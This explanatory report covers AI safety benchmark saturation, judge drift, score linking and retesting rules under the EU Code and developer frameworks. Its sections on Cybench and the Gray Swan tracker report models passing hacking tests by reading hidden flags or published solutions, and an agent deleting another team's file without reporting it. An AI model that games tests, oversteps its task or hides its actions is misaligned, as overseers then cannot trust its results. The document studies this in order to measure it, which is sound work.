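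The other consistent predictor was size, with larger benchmarks less saturated. This result comes partly from the formula, because having more items reduces the standard error and so lowers the index for any given gap. Using more items is still good advice, since a larger sample measures small differences more precisely.

The study found no meaningful difference in saturation between public benchmarks and those with private test data, but only four were private. If two of the four were saturated, the true share among private benchmarks could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%, which is too uncertain to conclude that keeping test data private doesn't help. The study also found no clear difference between multiple-choice and open-ended benchmarks, and this comparison is more informative because it had 28 of one and 31 of the other. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others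 of similar age.

Hardly any of this evidence concerns safety. Of the 60 benchmarks, only AIR-Bench, which tests responses to requests that laws and company policies forbid, is plainly a safety benchmark. TruthfulQA is borderline, as is RewardBench, which tests the models that developers use to score responses during training. The survey supports the general point that top scores often converge, but it can't show how quickly safety benchmarks saturate or what would slow that saturation.

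### Why safety tests need finer distinctions

A small difference between high scores matters more on a safety test than on a test of general knowledge. Safety scores of 99% and 97% mean failure rates of 1% and 3%, so the second model produces three times as many harmful responses to the same requests. A tester would need about 760 requests per model to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and about 7,800 per model to have the same chance of detecting a difference between 0.1% and 0.3%.

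A perfect score is even less precise than it looks. If a model has a true failure rate p, its chance of getting through 400 independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)⁴⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/400) ≈ 0.75%

A model that fails none of 400 trials could still have a true failure rate as high as 0.75%, at 95% confidence. This upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials. Two models could both pass all 400 requests even if one fails 0.7% of the time and the other 0.01%. Over a million similar requests, the first would give about 7,000 harmful responses and the second about 100.

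The saturation index would correctly show that this test can't separate the two models, but not how far apart they might be. Its standard error is zero when both scores are perfect, which could lead a reader to think that no uncertainty remains. A tester can prevent this by reporting the upper limit of 0.75% beside the score of zero. That limit assumes that the judge catches every harmful response and that the requests represent the ones the model will meet in use.

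Such limits are uncommon. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### Solved, outdated or contaminated

When all the best models reach a benchmark's ceiling, they may have learned to handle the whole class of requests it represents. Akhtar and colleagues point out that saturation is good news in that case. But models could also reach the ceiling because the test is out of date or has leaked into training data, and the scores alone can't show which explanation is right.

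Adaptive attacks can show whether a benchmark's stored attacks are outdated, as they did for Gemini 2.5. The requests can also become outdated, for example if a benchmark asks only for written instructions when people now use agents that can carry them out.

Detecting contamination requires a different comparison. Suppose a model fails 1% of 400 published requests and 6% of 400 new ones written to the same specification. That gap is nearly four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance, but the new requests may be harder. Running both sets on an older model whose training ended before the benchmark was public can help check this. If the older model does equally well on both sets, the newer model's gap points to contamination. The comparison of public and new prompts for guard classifiers had no such control.

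There is strong evidence that models are exposed to test items in training. Akhtar and colleagues cite one analysis that found GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been exposed to about 4.7 million benchmark samples. In another, GPT-4 and Claude filled in missing parts of test questions with implausible accuracy. This kind of test shows that a model has been exposed to the items, but not how much its score rose as a result. Safety scores are more likely to rise because a developer trains a model to refuse the published requests or close copies of them. The model can then score well by refusing text that resembles those requests, without having memorized any correct answers.

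A test's format or marking can also bring models' scores closer together. Switching BBQ from multiple-choice to open questions, for example, greatly narrowed the gaps between five models' scores. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark that OpenAI has stopped using, some tasks rejected correct solutions, so part of the plateau in scores came from faulty marking. OpenAI also found that scores increasingly reflected whether a model had trained on the software projects in the test.

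To show that a problem is solved, a developer needs low failure rates on new requests, in other wordings and languages, over repeated tries and under adaptive attack. The model should also answer harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones, because a model that refused everything would also get the top score.

### Saturation in a test of hacking ability

Some safety evaluations measure dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, so a high score is worrying. Once a model reaches the test's ceiling, the test can no longer show that the model's abilities are below a dangerous level. Developers report these results in system cards, which describe how they tested a new model.

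*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 called Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, "saturated" and gave pass rates near 100%. Kouremetis objects that Anthropic didn't check how many of those passes involved cheating. A model passes a challenge by producing a hidden piece of text called a flag. It can get the flag by breaking into the target as intended, or it can cheat by looking up a published solution or reading the flag from the files that run the test.

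Kouremetis gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three different prompts and audited all 1,518 runs. Under the ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, so they legitimately solved only 26.1% of the tasks. Instructions not to cheat reduced cheating, but eight models still passed tasks by cheating under the harshest prompt, which warned that cheating meant automatic failure.

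Earlier audits had found much less cheating. NIST, the US standards agency, detected it in 0.3% of its Cybench logs, and another study found it in 3.4% of successful runs. The audits covered different models and settings, so cheating may have been rarer in the earlier runs. NIST also warns that its review could have missed cases. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, treats the cheating rates from its automated monitor as lower bounds.

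A near-perfect pass rate isn't enough to establish that a test is saturated, because models can pass by cheating, though none of this shows that Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on Cybench. If cheating accounts for many of the passes, the developer may be able to restore the differences between models by blocking internet access and hiding the flags more securely. Harder tasks wouldn't help, since a model that can read the answer doesn't need to do the task. If an audit finds that nearly all the passes are legitimate, the developer needs harder tasks.

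### A new benchmark with a wide spread

One safety benchmark now measures how often an AI agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. It is one of 17 benchmarks in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026 as a public record of its tests of leading models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a run in which an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

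The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Among the 20 models tested, it ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, a gap wide enough to clearly distinguish those two models.

The benchmark is much less able to separate the leaders. Three other OpenAI models ranked behind Astra, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, which tied at 4.1%. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. If that is a 95% interval, the 3.3-point gap between Opus 5.5 and Astra is about two standard errors, not counting the uncertainty in Astra's score. With five repeats of each of the 25 scenarios, or 125 runs per model, the saturation index for the top five would be high, at about 0.77, though more runs would lower it.

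A benchmark can have a range of 62 points and still count as saturated, because the index covers only the five best models. The cheating scores clearly separate Astra from Gemini 3.8 Flash, but a company choosing between Astra and Opus 5.5 should give them little weight.

Gray Swan keeps its test items private to reduce the chance that they end up in training data, but this also prevents outsiders from checking whether the scenarios are fair. According to Faisal, AI developers also pay Gray Swan to test their models privately, but the company funds the public tests itself and has put its rules on conflicts of interest in writing.

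Gray Swan also runs competitions in which people try to break models whose names they don't know. In the November 2026 competition, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Results from different competitions are hard to compare, as with other adaptive tests.

### Requiring success every time

Testers can sometimes tell models apart again by changing the scoring rule, without writing harder questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) did this with questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Its 544 prompts form 136 families, each with one original question and three close variants. The benchmark measures reliability in general, not safety.

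On a single try, the top five of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly. Kelly and colleagues then gave credit for a family of four prompts only if the model answered every prompt correctly on all four tries, for sixteen correct answers in total. Under this rule, the same five models scored between 80.5% and 92.4%, so the gap between the highest and lowest scores grew from about two points to almost twelve.

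The stricter rule leaves only 136 families to score, which increases the noise, but the gap grows faster than the noise, from about 1.9 standard errors to 2.9. The saturation index, calculated with Akhtar and colleagues' default formula, falls from about 0.85 (high) to 0.48 (moderate).

A more lenient scoring rule has the opposite effect. For twelve representative models, Kelly and colleagues also counted a family as solved if the model got each prompt right at least once in four tries. All twelve scored between 98.5% and 100%, compared with 18.6% to 92.4% when they had to be right every time. Whether a set of questions is saturated can therefore depend on how the tester scores repeated tries.

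These scores don't estimate how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong in four tries. This removed questions that were already saturated. Visual questions accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so the ranking may reflect visual ability more than consistency in written work.

The same rule would suit many safety tests, because an attacker can repeat or reword a request. If failures were independent, a model that gave harmful responses 1% of the time would stay safe through sixteen tries 85% of the time, and one with a 3% rate would do so 61% of the time. The real gap would probably be smaller, because failures tend to cluster on particular prompts. The top five passed well over 61% of the families, the share expected from a 97% success rate on the easy questions if failures were independent.

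A strict rule, like an attack with many tries, also gives the judge more chances to wrongly flag a harmless response. Kelly and colleagues chose questions with answers that a tester can mark objectively, but a safety judge often has to interpret a response. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses, independently each time, a perfectly safe model would pass only about 72% of its sets of sixteen responses. A tester who adopts this rule should have people check the flagged responses.

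## How can scores be kept comparable over time?

No single remedy keeps safety scores comparable when the model, the judge, the prompts and the attacks can all change. The table shows what each main remedy corrects, what it requires and what it leaves uncorrected.

| Remedy | Problem it corrects | Main cost | What it leaves uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact version and date labels | Readers apply a score to the wrong model or compare scores from different judges | Careful records | The size of any change |
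| Rescoring stored responses | Different judges graded the old and new models | Secure storage and regrading | Errors in the new judge, outdated or leaked prompts |
| Frozen judge with public weights | The judge's owner retrains or withdraws it | Hardware to run it | Falling accuracy on new kinds of response |
| Control set | The judge changes without notice | Regular regrading, and human labels at the start | Errors on kinds of response missing from the set |
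| Periodic human checks | The judge makes more mistakes on newer models | Labelling in every round | Changes in people's own standards |
| Overlap period | Replacing the judge breaks the series | Grading everything twice | Mistakes that both judges make |
| Fresh private prompts, linked to old ones | Prompts leak or become outdated | Writing and calibrating new prompts | Judge errors, leaks of the shared prompts |
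| Retirement rules | People keep citing a test that no longer separates models | An interrupted series | Misuse of scores already published |

### Labels and stored responses

Version labels are the easiest remedy, and most other remedies depend on them. *The Moving Target*, the audit of twelve open models, recommends reporting the exact checkpoint and evaluation date with every safety score. For a model with public weights, the label can be a hash, a short code calculated from the model's files that changes if any weight changes. For a model available only through a company's interface, an outside tester can usually record only the model's name, the interface and the date.

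The judge and the settings need labels too. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and wrote a checklist for designing better ones. They recommend recording the random seeds, the model's settings, the judge's version, and the exact wording of the system prompt and grading instructions. Applying the checklist to AIR-Bench 2024, they found that its developers had named GPT-4o as the judge but had not fully recorded its settings or how they accessed it. Someone who repeated the grading and got a different score would struggle to find out why.

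Benchmarks also change, as their developers fix errors in prompts or scoring. In EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used open-source testing program, each test has a version number. Contributors raise the number whenever a change would break comparisons with earlier results, and record the date and what they changed, according to Hartmann and colleagues. Readers can use the number to see that two scores may not be comparable, but not to convert one into the other.

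To make old scores comparable with new ones, someone has to grade the old responses again, which is possible only if the tester kept them. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend publishing the responses, their scores, the code and the date of scoring. *The Moving Target* kept only totals, so correcting a fault in its grading would mean running all twelve models again. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing results prompt by prompt across the field.

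Stored responses can also show whether a version label is still accurate. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected the answers of 192 models to eight safety benchmarks. They later sent 500 of the prompts to 16 online model services again. By matching the new answers to the stored ones, they correctly identified 13 of the 14 distinct models behind those services. A model doesn't repeat its answers exactly, so the comparison has to allow for ordinary variation. The comparison might also miss a model trained to evade it.

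Publishing every prompt and stored response would release some usable instructions for causing harm, and the prompts could end up in training data. A tester can instead keep the text in a restricted archive and publish only scores and identifiers, but outsiders then depend on the tester for any regrading.

### Rescoring an old model

Suppose a developer published an attack success rate (ASR) of 12% for an old model. A year later, a new model scores 15% on the same prompts and attacks, but a new judge graded it. The tester then has the new judge grade the old model's stored responses, and 18% of them count as harmful, so the new model has the lower ASR when the same judge grades both.

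| | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 12% | 18% |
| New model | not graded | 15% |

Under the new judge, the new model is three percentage points better than the old one. The figure appeared to rise from 12% to 15% because changing the judge added six points and changing the model subtracted three.

The improvement may still be due to chance. If the test had 520 prompts, the difference between 18% and 15% would be only about 1.3 standard errors. Comparing the two models' results prompt by prompt usually gives a more precise estimate of the difference, which is another reason to keep individual results as well as totals. The new judge might also misread one model's style more often than the other's, so people should grade a sample of each model's responses.

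Rescoring can't correct for leaked prompts, because it changes the grades and not the responses. If the new model's developer trained it on the test prompts, it may refuse them and still answer similar requests that it has never seen. The new judge would correctly mark those refusals as safe, but the 15% would still underestimate how often the model responds unsafely to other prompts. Rescoring also doesn't help if the attacks are outdated, because both the 18% and the 15% would then describe resistance to methods that serious attackers no longer use. To check for either problem, the tester has to send new prompts and attacks to both models, and the old one may no longer be available.

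Pozzobon and colleagues recommend rescoring whenever researchers compare a new method with published results. If the earlier researchers didn't release their responses, readers should assume that the old scores are out of date. For a leaderboard that adds models over time, they propose rescoring a fixed control set of stored responses with every addition. If the control set's scores change, the operators should rescore every earlier model. If they can't rescore a model, they should mark its result as outdated or remove it.

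### What a control set can miss

Researchers can detect a change in the judge with an unlabeled control set, but they need human labels to tell whether the judge has become more accurate.

A single total for the control set can hide a serious change in the judge. In the earlier example, retraining cut the judge's true positive rate from 90% to 80% and raised its false positive rate from 2% to 10%. On a control set of 50 harmful and 50 harmless responses, the judge would flag 46 before retraining (45 harmful and one harmless) and 45 afterwards (40 harmful and five harmless). The total falls by only one, although the same change more than doubled the benchmark score of a model with a 5% harm rate. The tester should therefore report results for harmful and harmless responses separately, and include plenty of harmless ones, because false positives have the most influence on the scores of fairly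 safe models.

Regular checks also produce false alarms if the tester uses an ordinary significance test each time, because every repetition is another chance to be wrong. Li simulated the common practice of repeating a test at the 5% level whenever a new grade arrives. This practice raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs where nothing had changed.

Li's alternative works like a series of bets against the claim that the judge is unchanged. The monitor mixes human-labelled responses into the judge's normal work and tracks the gap between its grades and the labels. The bets start with a stake of 1, which grows when the gap moves away from its original value. The monitor raises an alarm when the stake reaches

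threshold = 2 × (number of grading criteria) / (accepted chance of a false alarm)

With five criteria and a maximum 5% chance of a false alarm, the threshold is 200. If the judge hasn't changed, the probability of ever reaching it is at most 5%, however often the team checks.

Li tried this on two real changes. When Gemini 3.5 Flash silently replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, the monitor identified a change in the judge in all 60 runs. When the judge received stricter instructions, the monitor correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on one dataset and all 240 runs on another. The judges were grading the general quality of answers and summaries, so detection rates may differ for judges that grade harm.

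The team has to give the judge labelled responses often enough to detect a change in its scoring before the main scores trigger their own alarm. Otherwise the team may blame the product first. If both alarms go off close together, Li's rule attributes the change to the judge, so the team could miss a simultaneous decline in the product until it has dealt with the judge.

### Human checks on new responses

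A judge can give the same grades to the control set for years while making more mistakes on newer models' responses. To detect this, people have to label some of the new responses in every round of testing.

People should label responses that the judge passed as safe as well as those it flagged. Suppose a judge flags 64 of 1,000 responses, and people find that 45 of the 64 are harmful. They also label 200 of the 936 unflagged responses and find one harmful response. This suggests that the judge missed about five harmful responses among the 936, so about 50 of the 1,000 responses are harmful, a rate of 5%.

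The estimate of how many harmful responses the judge missed is very uncertain. With one harmful response in a sample of 200 unflagged responses, the 95% interval for the share that are harmful runs from nearly zero to 2.8%. The judge could therefore have missed as many as 26 harmful responses, which would put the true rate at about 7%. Labelling more of the unflagged responses narrows this range, but it takes up most of the effort in a careful check.

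Human standards can also change, as they did among visitors to Chatbot Arena. The tester can measure this by mixing in responses from earlier rounds without telling the labellers which they are.

### Frozen and updated judges

Keeping the same judge for years risks falling accuracy, but updating it means new scores are no longer comparable with old ones. Testers can keep the same judge only if nobody else can change it. Hartmann and colleagues advise new projects to use models with public weights and clear versions, and to rely on human labels where possible. But they found no existing toxicity classifier that both lets users stay on a fixed version and has a clear definition of what it measures.

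Updating a judge does not necessarily make it more accurate, either. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) compared successive judges on four datasets of judgments. Accuracy rose clearly from the 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 to the 4-billion version, but it did not rise reliably at any further step up to 32 billion parameters, or between any successive releases of MiniMax's M2 models. Testers should therefore measure a new judge's accuracy before adopting it.

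The usual compromise is an overlap period, in which both judges grade the same responses from several models before the tester retires the old judge. In the rescoring example, this would fill in the table's missing cell. If the old judge gave the new model 9%, both judges would rate the new model safer than the old one. If it gave 14%, the judges would rank the two models differently, and people would need to grade the responses that the judges graded differently.

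An overlap also shows whether the tester can convert old scores to the new scale. The old model's ASR rose from 12% to 18%, but adding six points to every old score often fails. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) explains that a new judge can be stricter on some criteria and more lenient on others. This changes the ranking of some responses, and no single formula can restore the original order. Perspective's update had this effect when it raised the scores of some prompts and lowered those of most others.

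The study recommends running the new judge on a fixed set of responses before it grades anything important. If all the scores have shifted by a similar amount, a simple correction is enough. If the ranking has changed, the tester should rescore the old responses. If the new judge can't distinguish responses that need to be told apart, the tester shouldn't use it.

The variety of models in an overlap matters more than its length, because a judge's errors depend on how a model writes. The tester has to run the overlap before the old judge's owner shuts it down. Conversion errors also accumulate with each change of judge. If each conversion has an independent standard error of one percentage point, a score converted four times has a standard error of about two points, because independent errors grow with the square root of the number of conversions.

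### Linking new prompts to old ones

Even with these remedies, prompts that have leaked or become outdated still need to be replaced. The new prompts may be easier or harder than the old ones, so a fall in ASR could come from easier prompts instead of a safer model.

Exam boards face the same difficulty because they can't keep setting questions that candidates remember. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) describes the standard solution, which is to change most of the test but keep some shared questions, known as anchor items. The statistical model assumes that the anchor items are equally difficult on both occasions, so a change in the results on those items must come from the candidates. Examiners can then use the anchor items to estimate how hard the new questions are.

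Most such methods use item response theory. It gives each candidate an ability (θ) and each question a difficulty (b) and a discrimination (a). In a safety test, the candidates are models, and ability means a tendency to respond safely. The version that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used is

chance of a safe response = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

When a model's ability equals the prompt's difficulty, the chance of a safe answer is 50%. Discrimination determines how steeply that chance rises with ability. A simple safety score counts every prompt equally, but this formula accounts for which prompts a model answered safely, so it can place models that received different prompts on one scale.

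Suppose an old model responds safely to 80% of a set of prompts. A new model responds safely to 90% of the same prompts and 80% of a new private set. For simplicity, all prompts have a discrimination of 1 and the prompts within each set are equally difficult. On the shared prompts, the old model's odds of a safe response are 4 to 1 and the new model's are 9 to 1, so the new model's odds are 2.25 times as high. The formula implies that this ratio also holds on the private set, where the new model's odds are 4 to 1, so the old model's would be about 1.8 to 1.

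| | Shared prompts | New private prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 80% safe | 64% safe (predicted) |
| New model | 90% safe | 80% safe |

Each model scored 80% on the test in use at the time, but the new model's test had harder prompts. Without the shared prompts, a reader would have concluded that nothing had improved.

### When the shared prompts leak

The calculation fails if contamination has made the shared prompts easier for the new model alone. Suppose the developer trained the new model on those prompts, and that it would otherwise have responded safely to 80% of them, like the old model. The two models would then be equally safe, and the new prompts would be no harder than the shared ones. But the results would match the table, so the calculation would wrongly show a safer model and harder prompts.

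As in other contamination checks, running the old model on the new prompts can show whether they are harder or the shared prompts leaked. The old model should respond safely to about 64% of the new prompts if they are harder, and to about 80% if the shared prompts leaked. With 400 prompts of each kind, those results would differ by about 2.7 standard errors, after allowing for uncertainty in the prediction.

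Common-person linking connects two tests by giving both to the same models. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) points out that this suits language models particularly well, because every model can answer every question, which is rarely feasible with people. However, the old model must still be available, and its training must not have included either set of prompts.

If only some of the shared prompts have leaked, they should stand out because they have become much easier than the rest, and the tester can stop using them as anchors. If they have all leaked to the same extent, the tester can't tell a leak from a real improvement using their results alone.

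Evidence on whether items keep their difficulty comes mainly from tests of knowledge. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* examined 122 models' answers to 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro. The estimated difficulties stayed fairly stable across resamples of the models and when each developer's models were left out in turn. This is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out leaked questions, because if every developer had trained on the same public questions, leaving one out would change little.

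*Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) found that many questions in several capability benchmarks had unusually high guessing rates, meaning that even weak models were likely to answer them correctly. This could indicate contamination. Safety prompts may be at greater risk than knowledge questions, because developers deliberately train models to refuse known harmful requests.

Keeping the shared prompts private reduces the risk. But testing a commercial model through its developer's service means sending the developer the prompts, so even a private set becomes less secure each time it is used. A benchmark's operators can limit this by using each private prompt for only a few rounds and replacing some of the anchors each round.

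### Recent uses with AI benchmarks

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to AI. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, combines results from many capability benchmarks on one scale to compare models evaluated years apart on different tests.

Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, built several scales, including one for refusing harmful requests and one for needlessly refusing harmless ones. Nine reference models answered each prompt 40 times, and the results set the prompt's difficulty. A new model then answers prompts from this bank. If nearly all of them are too easy or too hard for it, an automated search generates prompts that the model passes about half the time. The nine reference models answer these too, which places the new prompts on the original scale.

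The method assumes that the reference models cover the range of abilities to be measured, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that future models may fall outside it. The method can't precisely estimate the difficulty of a prompt that all nine reference models fail, because the results show only that it is hard. The reference models also have to remain available, so an operator is better off choosing ones with public weights.

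A single scale for safety in general would be misleading. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one underlying tendency explained only 47% of the variation in models' results across the eight benchmarks, while three, which they call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. Models that did well on HarmBench also tended to do well on SORRY-Bench, but models that did well on either tended to do worse on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether models answer harmless requests that look harmful. Linking works only between prompts that test the same tendency, so an operator who extended a HarmBench series with OR-Bench prompts would change what the series measures.

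Item response theory can also shorten retests. For HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, about ten prompts chosen to suit each model predicted the full score with 18% to 34% less error than ten random prompts. But with 50 prompts, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that the most informative prompts for today's models may not be informative for future ones, so a short test needs recalibrating as models change.

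### Rules for updating and retiring a benchmark

Akhtar and colleagues, who measured the saturation of 60 benchmarks, recommend setting rules at the design stage for revising, expanding or retiring a benchmark once the leading models' scores are statistically indistinguishable. They suggest refreshing the prompts periodically and rotating hidden subsets until then. Setting the rules early matters because, by the time a benchmark is saturated, several developers will have near-perfect scores that they would like to keep citing.

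Operators could, for example, adopt a rule to stop ranking models on a test version once the best and fifth-best scores have been within the margin of error for two rounds in a row. They would then run all current models on both the old and new versions to link the two sets of scores. They could keep using the old version to check that later models haven't become worse, because a saturated test still works for that purpose.

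Such planning would be a change for most safety benchmarks. Yu and colleagues found that 89% of the 210 they reviewed used fixed, predefined data. Several items on their checklist deal with drift:

- check for contamination and track how long the test data remain valid;
- report how much scores vary across random seeds, rewordings and versions of the judge;
- record versions of the model, judge, grading rules and labelling instructions;
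- describe how and when the benchmark will change, with updates timed according to risk.

They rate the second and fourth of these as moderate in effort. Their worked example, AIR-Bench 2024, had a human-validated judge and a plan to update its risk categories, but no contamination check or confidence intervals. Comparing versions of the judge, as the checklist recommends, would show how much a new judge changes the scores, but the checklist doesn't include rescoring earlier models after the judge changes. A benchmark could therefore satisfy every item and still produce new scores that aren't comparable with its old ones.

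MLCommons, a nonprofit whose AI safety working group includes people from industry, universities and civil society, is responsible for the safety benchmark AILuminate. Hartmann and colleagues cite AILuminate as a model of independent governance because MLCommons maintains numbered public versions and doesn't depend on a single company. In 2022, Meta handed another benchmarking project, Dynabench, to MLCommons instead of closing it.

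*AILuminate* (2025) describes the first full version, which includes its own automated evaluator, plans for improved prompts, and a reference system. A reference system is a model, or group of models, given the same test as the others for comparison. If the operators retest it after each change to the prompts or the judge, they can report whether a new model does better or worse than the reference, a comparison that is more stable than a raw rate.

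A change of judge can still distort the comparison. Suppose the reference system gives harmful responses to 5% of prompts and a new model to 10%, so the new model is twice as harmful. The judge in the earlier example would have flagged 6.4% and 10.8% of responses before its retraining, and 13.5% and 17.0% after it. The new model would seem 1.7 times as harmful as the reference system with the original judge and 1.3 times as harmful with the retrained one. Comparing against the reference system removes much of the jump in the raw score, but the operators still need the judge's error rates to recover the real difference.

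## When do developers and regulators require a changed model to be tested again?

A full safety assessment takes weeks, and developers often change their models faster than that. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), the European Union's voluntary guide to its rules for AI developers, describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of severe risks. A developer that updated its model every week would release about four newer versions before it finished testing the first.

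Testing only named releases takes less work but can miss important changes. Developers sometimes change a model without changing its name, and even a minor numbered update can change a safety score a lot, as happened with Claude Fable 5.1. A common compromise is to run quick tests often and slow ones rarely, though someone still has to decide which changes should trigger each kind. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), every model in scope goes through automated tests before release, and OpenAI adds slower work, such as expert red-teaming, if it needs more evidence.

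### What each trigger would miss

| Trigger | Example | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Six months since the last assessment | A harmful change made soon after the last assessment |
| Added training compute | A fourfold increase | Fine-tuning on a little data, new tools, a weaker guard |
| Measured capability gain | A much higher score on a hacking test | Weaker refusals in a model that is no more capable |
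| Changed safeguard | A retrained guard classifier | An unchanged guard that works less well on an updated model |
| Observed incident | A user gets real help with a cyberattack | Harm that nobody detects or reports |

A fixed schedule is easy to check, but a short interval can lower the quality of the tests. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company used to reassess its models after three months of accumulated improvements from post-training, which follows a model's initial training. It found that its teams were prioritizing frequent evaluations over more thorough ones and better methods. In October 2024 it changed the trigger to six months or a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. The current policy has no compute trigger.

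Fine-tuning on a handful of examples can weaken a model's refusals, so compute is a poor guide to whether they have changed. A capability trigger works better for dangerous skills. OpenAI's early assessment of its model Astra suggested that it might reach the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. After further evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced in September 2026 that the model had reached that level. But a capability trigger depends on regular capability tests, and it wouldn't detect that a model had only become more likely to misuse the skills it already had.

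None of the five triggers requires a retest when the model and its safeguards stay the same but the old test result becomes unreliable, for example because someone publishes a new attack. Developers therefore need a combination of triggers, including one for new evidence about the tests.

### What counts as a material change

The EU Code covers models that may pose "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable general-purpose models. Following it is one way to comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission was due to begin enforcing the Act's rules for these models on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Code and the companies' own frameworks mainly address severe harms, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, so a company could follow both and still advertise an outdated score on an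 ordinary safety benchmark.

Under the Code, a developer has to reassess a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its justification for accepting the model's risks. The examples include:

- a material change in the model's capabilities, tendencies or access to tools, such as through further training or more computing power per answer;
- a material change in how people use the model or build it into products;
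- a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one;
- much better test methods, or evidence that earlier tests don't reflect real behaviour.

Because of the last example, benchmark drift can require a new assessment even if the model hasn't changed. Evidence that most of the test prompts had leaked into training data might be enough.

The Code doesn't specify how large a change must be to count as material, but it requires developers to list in advance the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would fail, and to reassess the model if one occurs. A condition such as "the harm rate on our private prompts exceeds 2%" would be easy to apply, while a vaguer one would leave the developer to judge whether to reassess.

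A developer that deliberately makes a material change has to finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model. For its most capable models, it also has to send the EU's AI Office an updated report at least every six months. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities, propensities (behavioural tendencies) and affordances (such as access to tools) haven't changed, or if it will release a more capable model within a month.

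OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets these legal duties, words the first exemption more loosely. OpenAI considers a six-month update unnecessary if the model's capabilities "have not materially changed", without mentioning propensities or affordances. A model that had become more willing to answer harmful requests, but no more capable, would lose the exemption under the Code but could keep it under OpenAI's wording. OpenAI's general rule about undermined justifications might still require an update. The published framework summarizes a fuller document, which may follow the Code more closely.

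The Code also requires developers to run quick tests between full assessments, at suitable trigger points throughout a model's life. But OpenAI says that it "may from time to time" run such tests, for example when it releases an updated model.

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report covering all its public models every three to six months. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than any model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. It also publishes one within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Anthropic doesn't give a numerical threshold for "significantly". A public update that weakened refusals without adding capability wouldn't require a separate analysis under this rule, although Anthropic also publishes a system card with each new model.

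OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to every new frontier model that the company plans to release. It also applies to significant changes in how OpenAI offers an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it, if those changes mean the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply. The framework covers smaller updates if they bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability", so OpenAI has to test updates it expects to be minor to find such increases.

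These rules may soon change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. That would require a check during training, before there is a new model to release. OpenAI was still writing the detailed rules.

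Google DeepMind's own Frontier Safety Framework reached version 3.0 in September 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have also signed the EU Code, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. By signing, Google accepted the Code's rules on changed models, whatever its own framework adds.

### Retrained guard classifiers

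The Code, Anthropic's policy, OpenAI's governance framework and the main text of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework don't list retraining a guard classifier as an automatic reason for a new test. Each has broader rules that could apply.

The Code treats filters on a model's inputs and outputs as safety mitigations. Developers must test how well these filters withstand attacks, and must test them more thoroughly the more the safety case depends on them. If retraining made a filter materially weaker, that could undermine the justification for accepting the model's risks and so require a new assessment. But the developer may not know the filter is weaker until after testing it.

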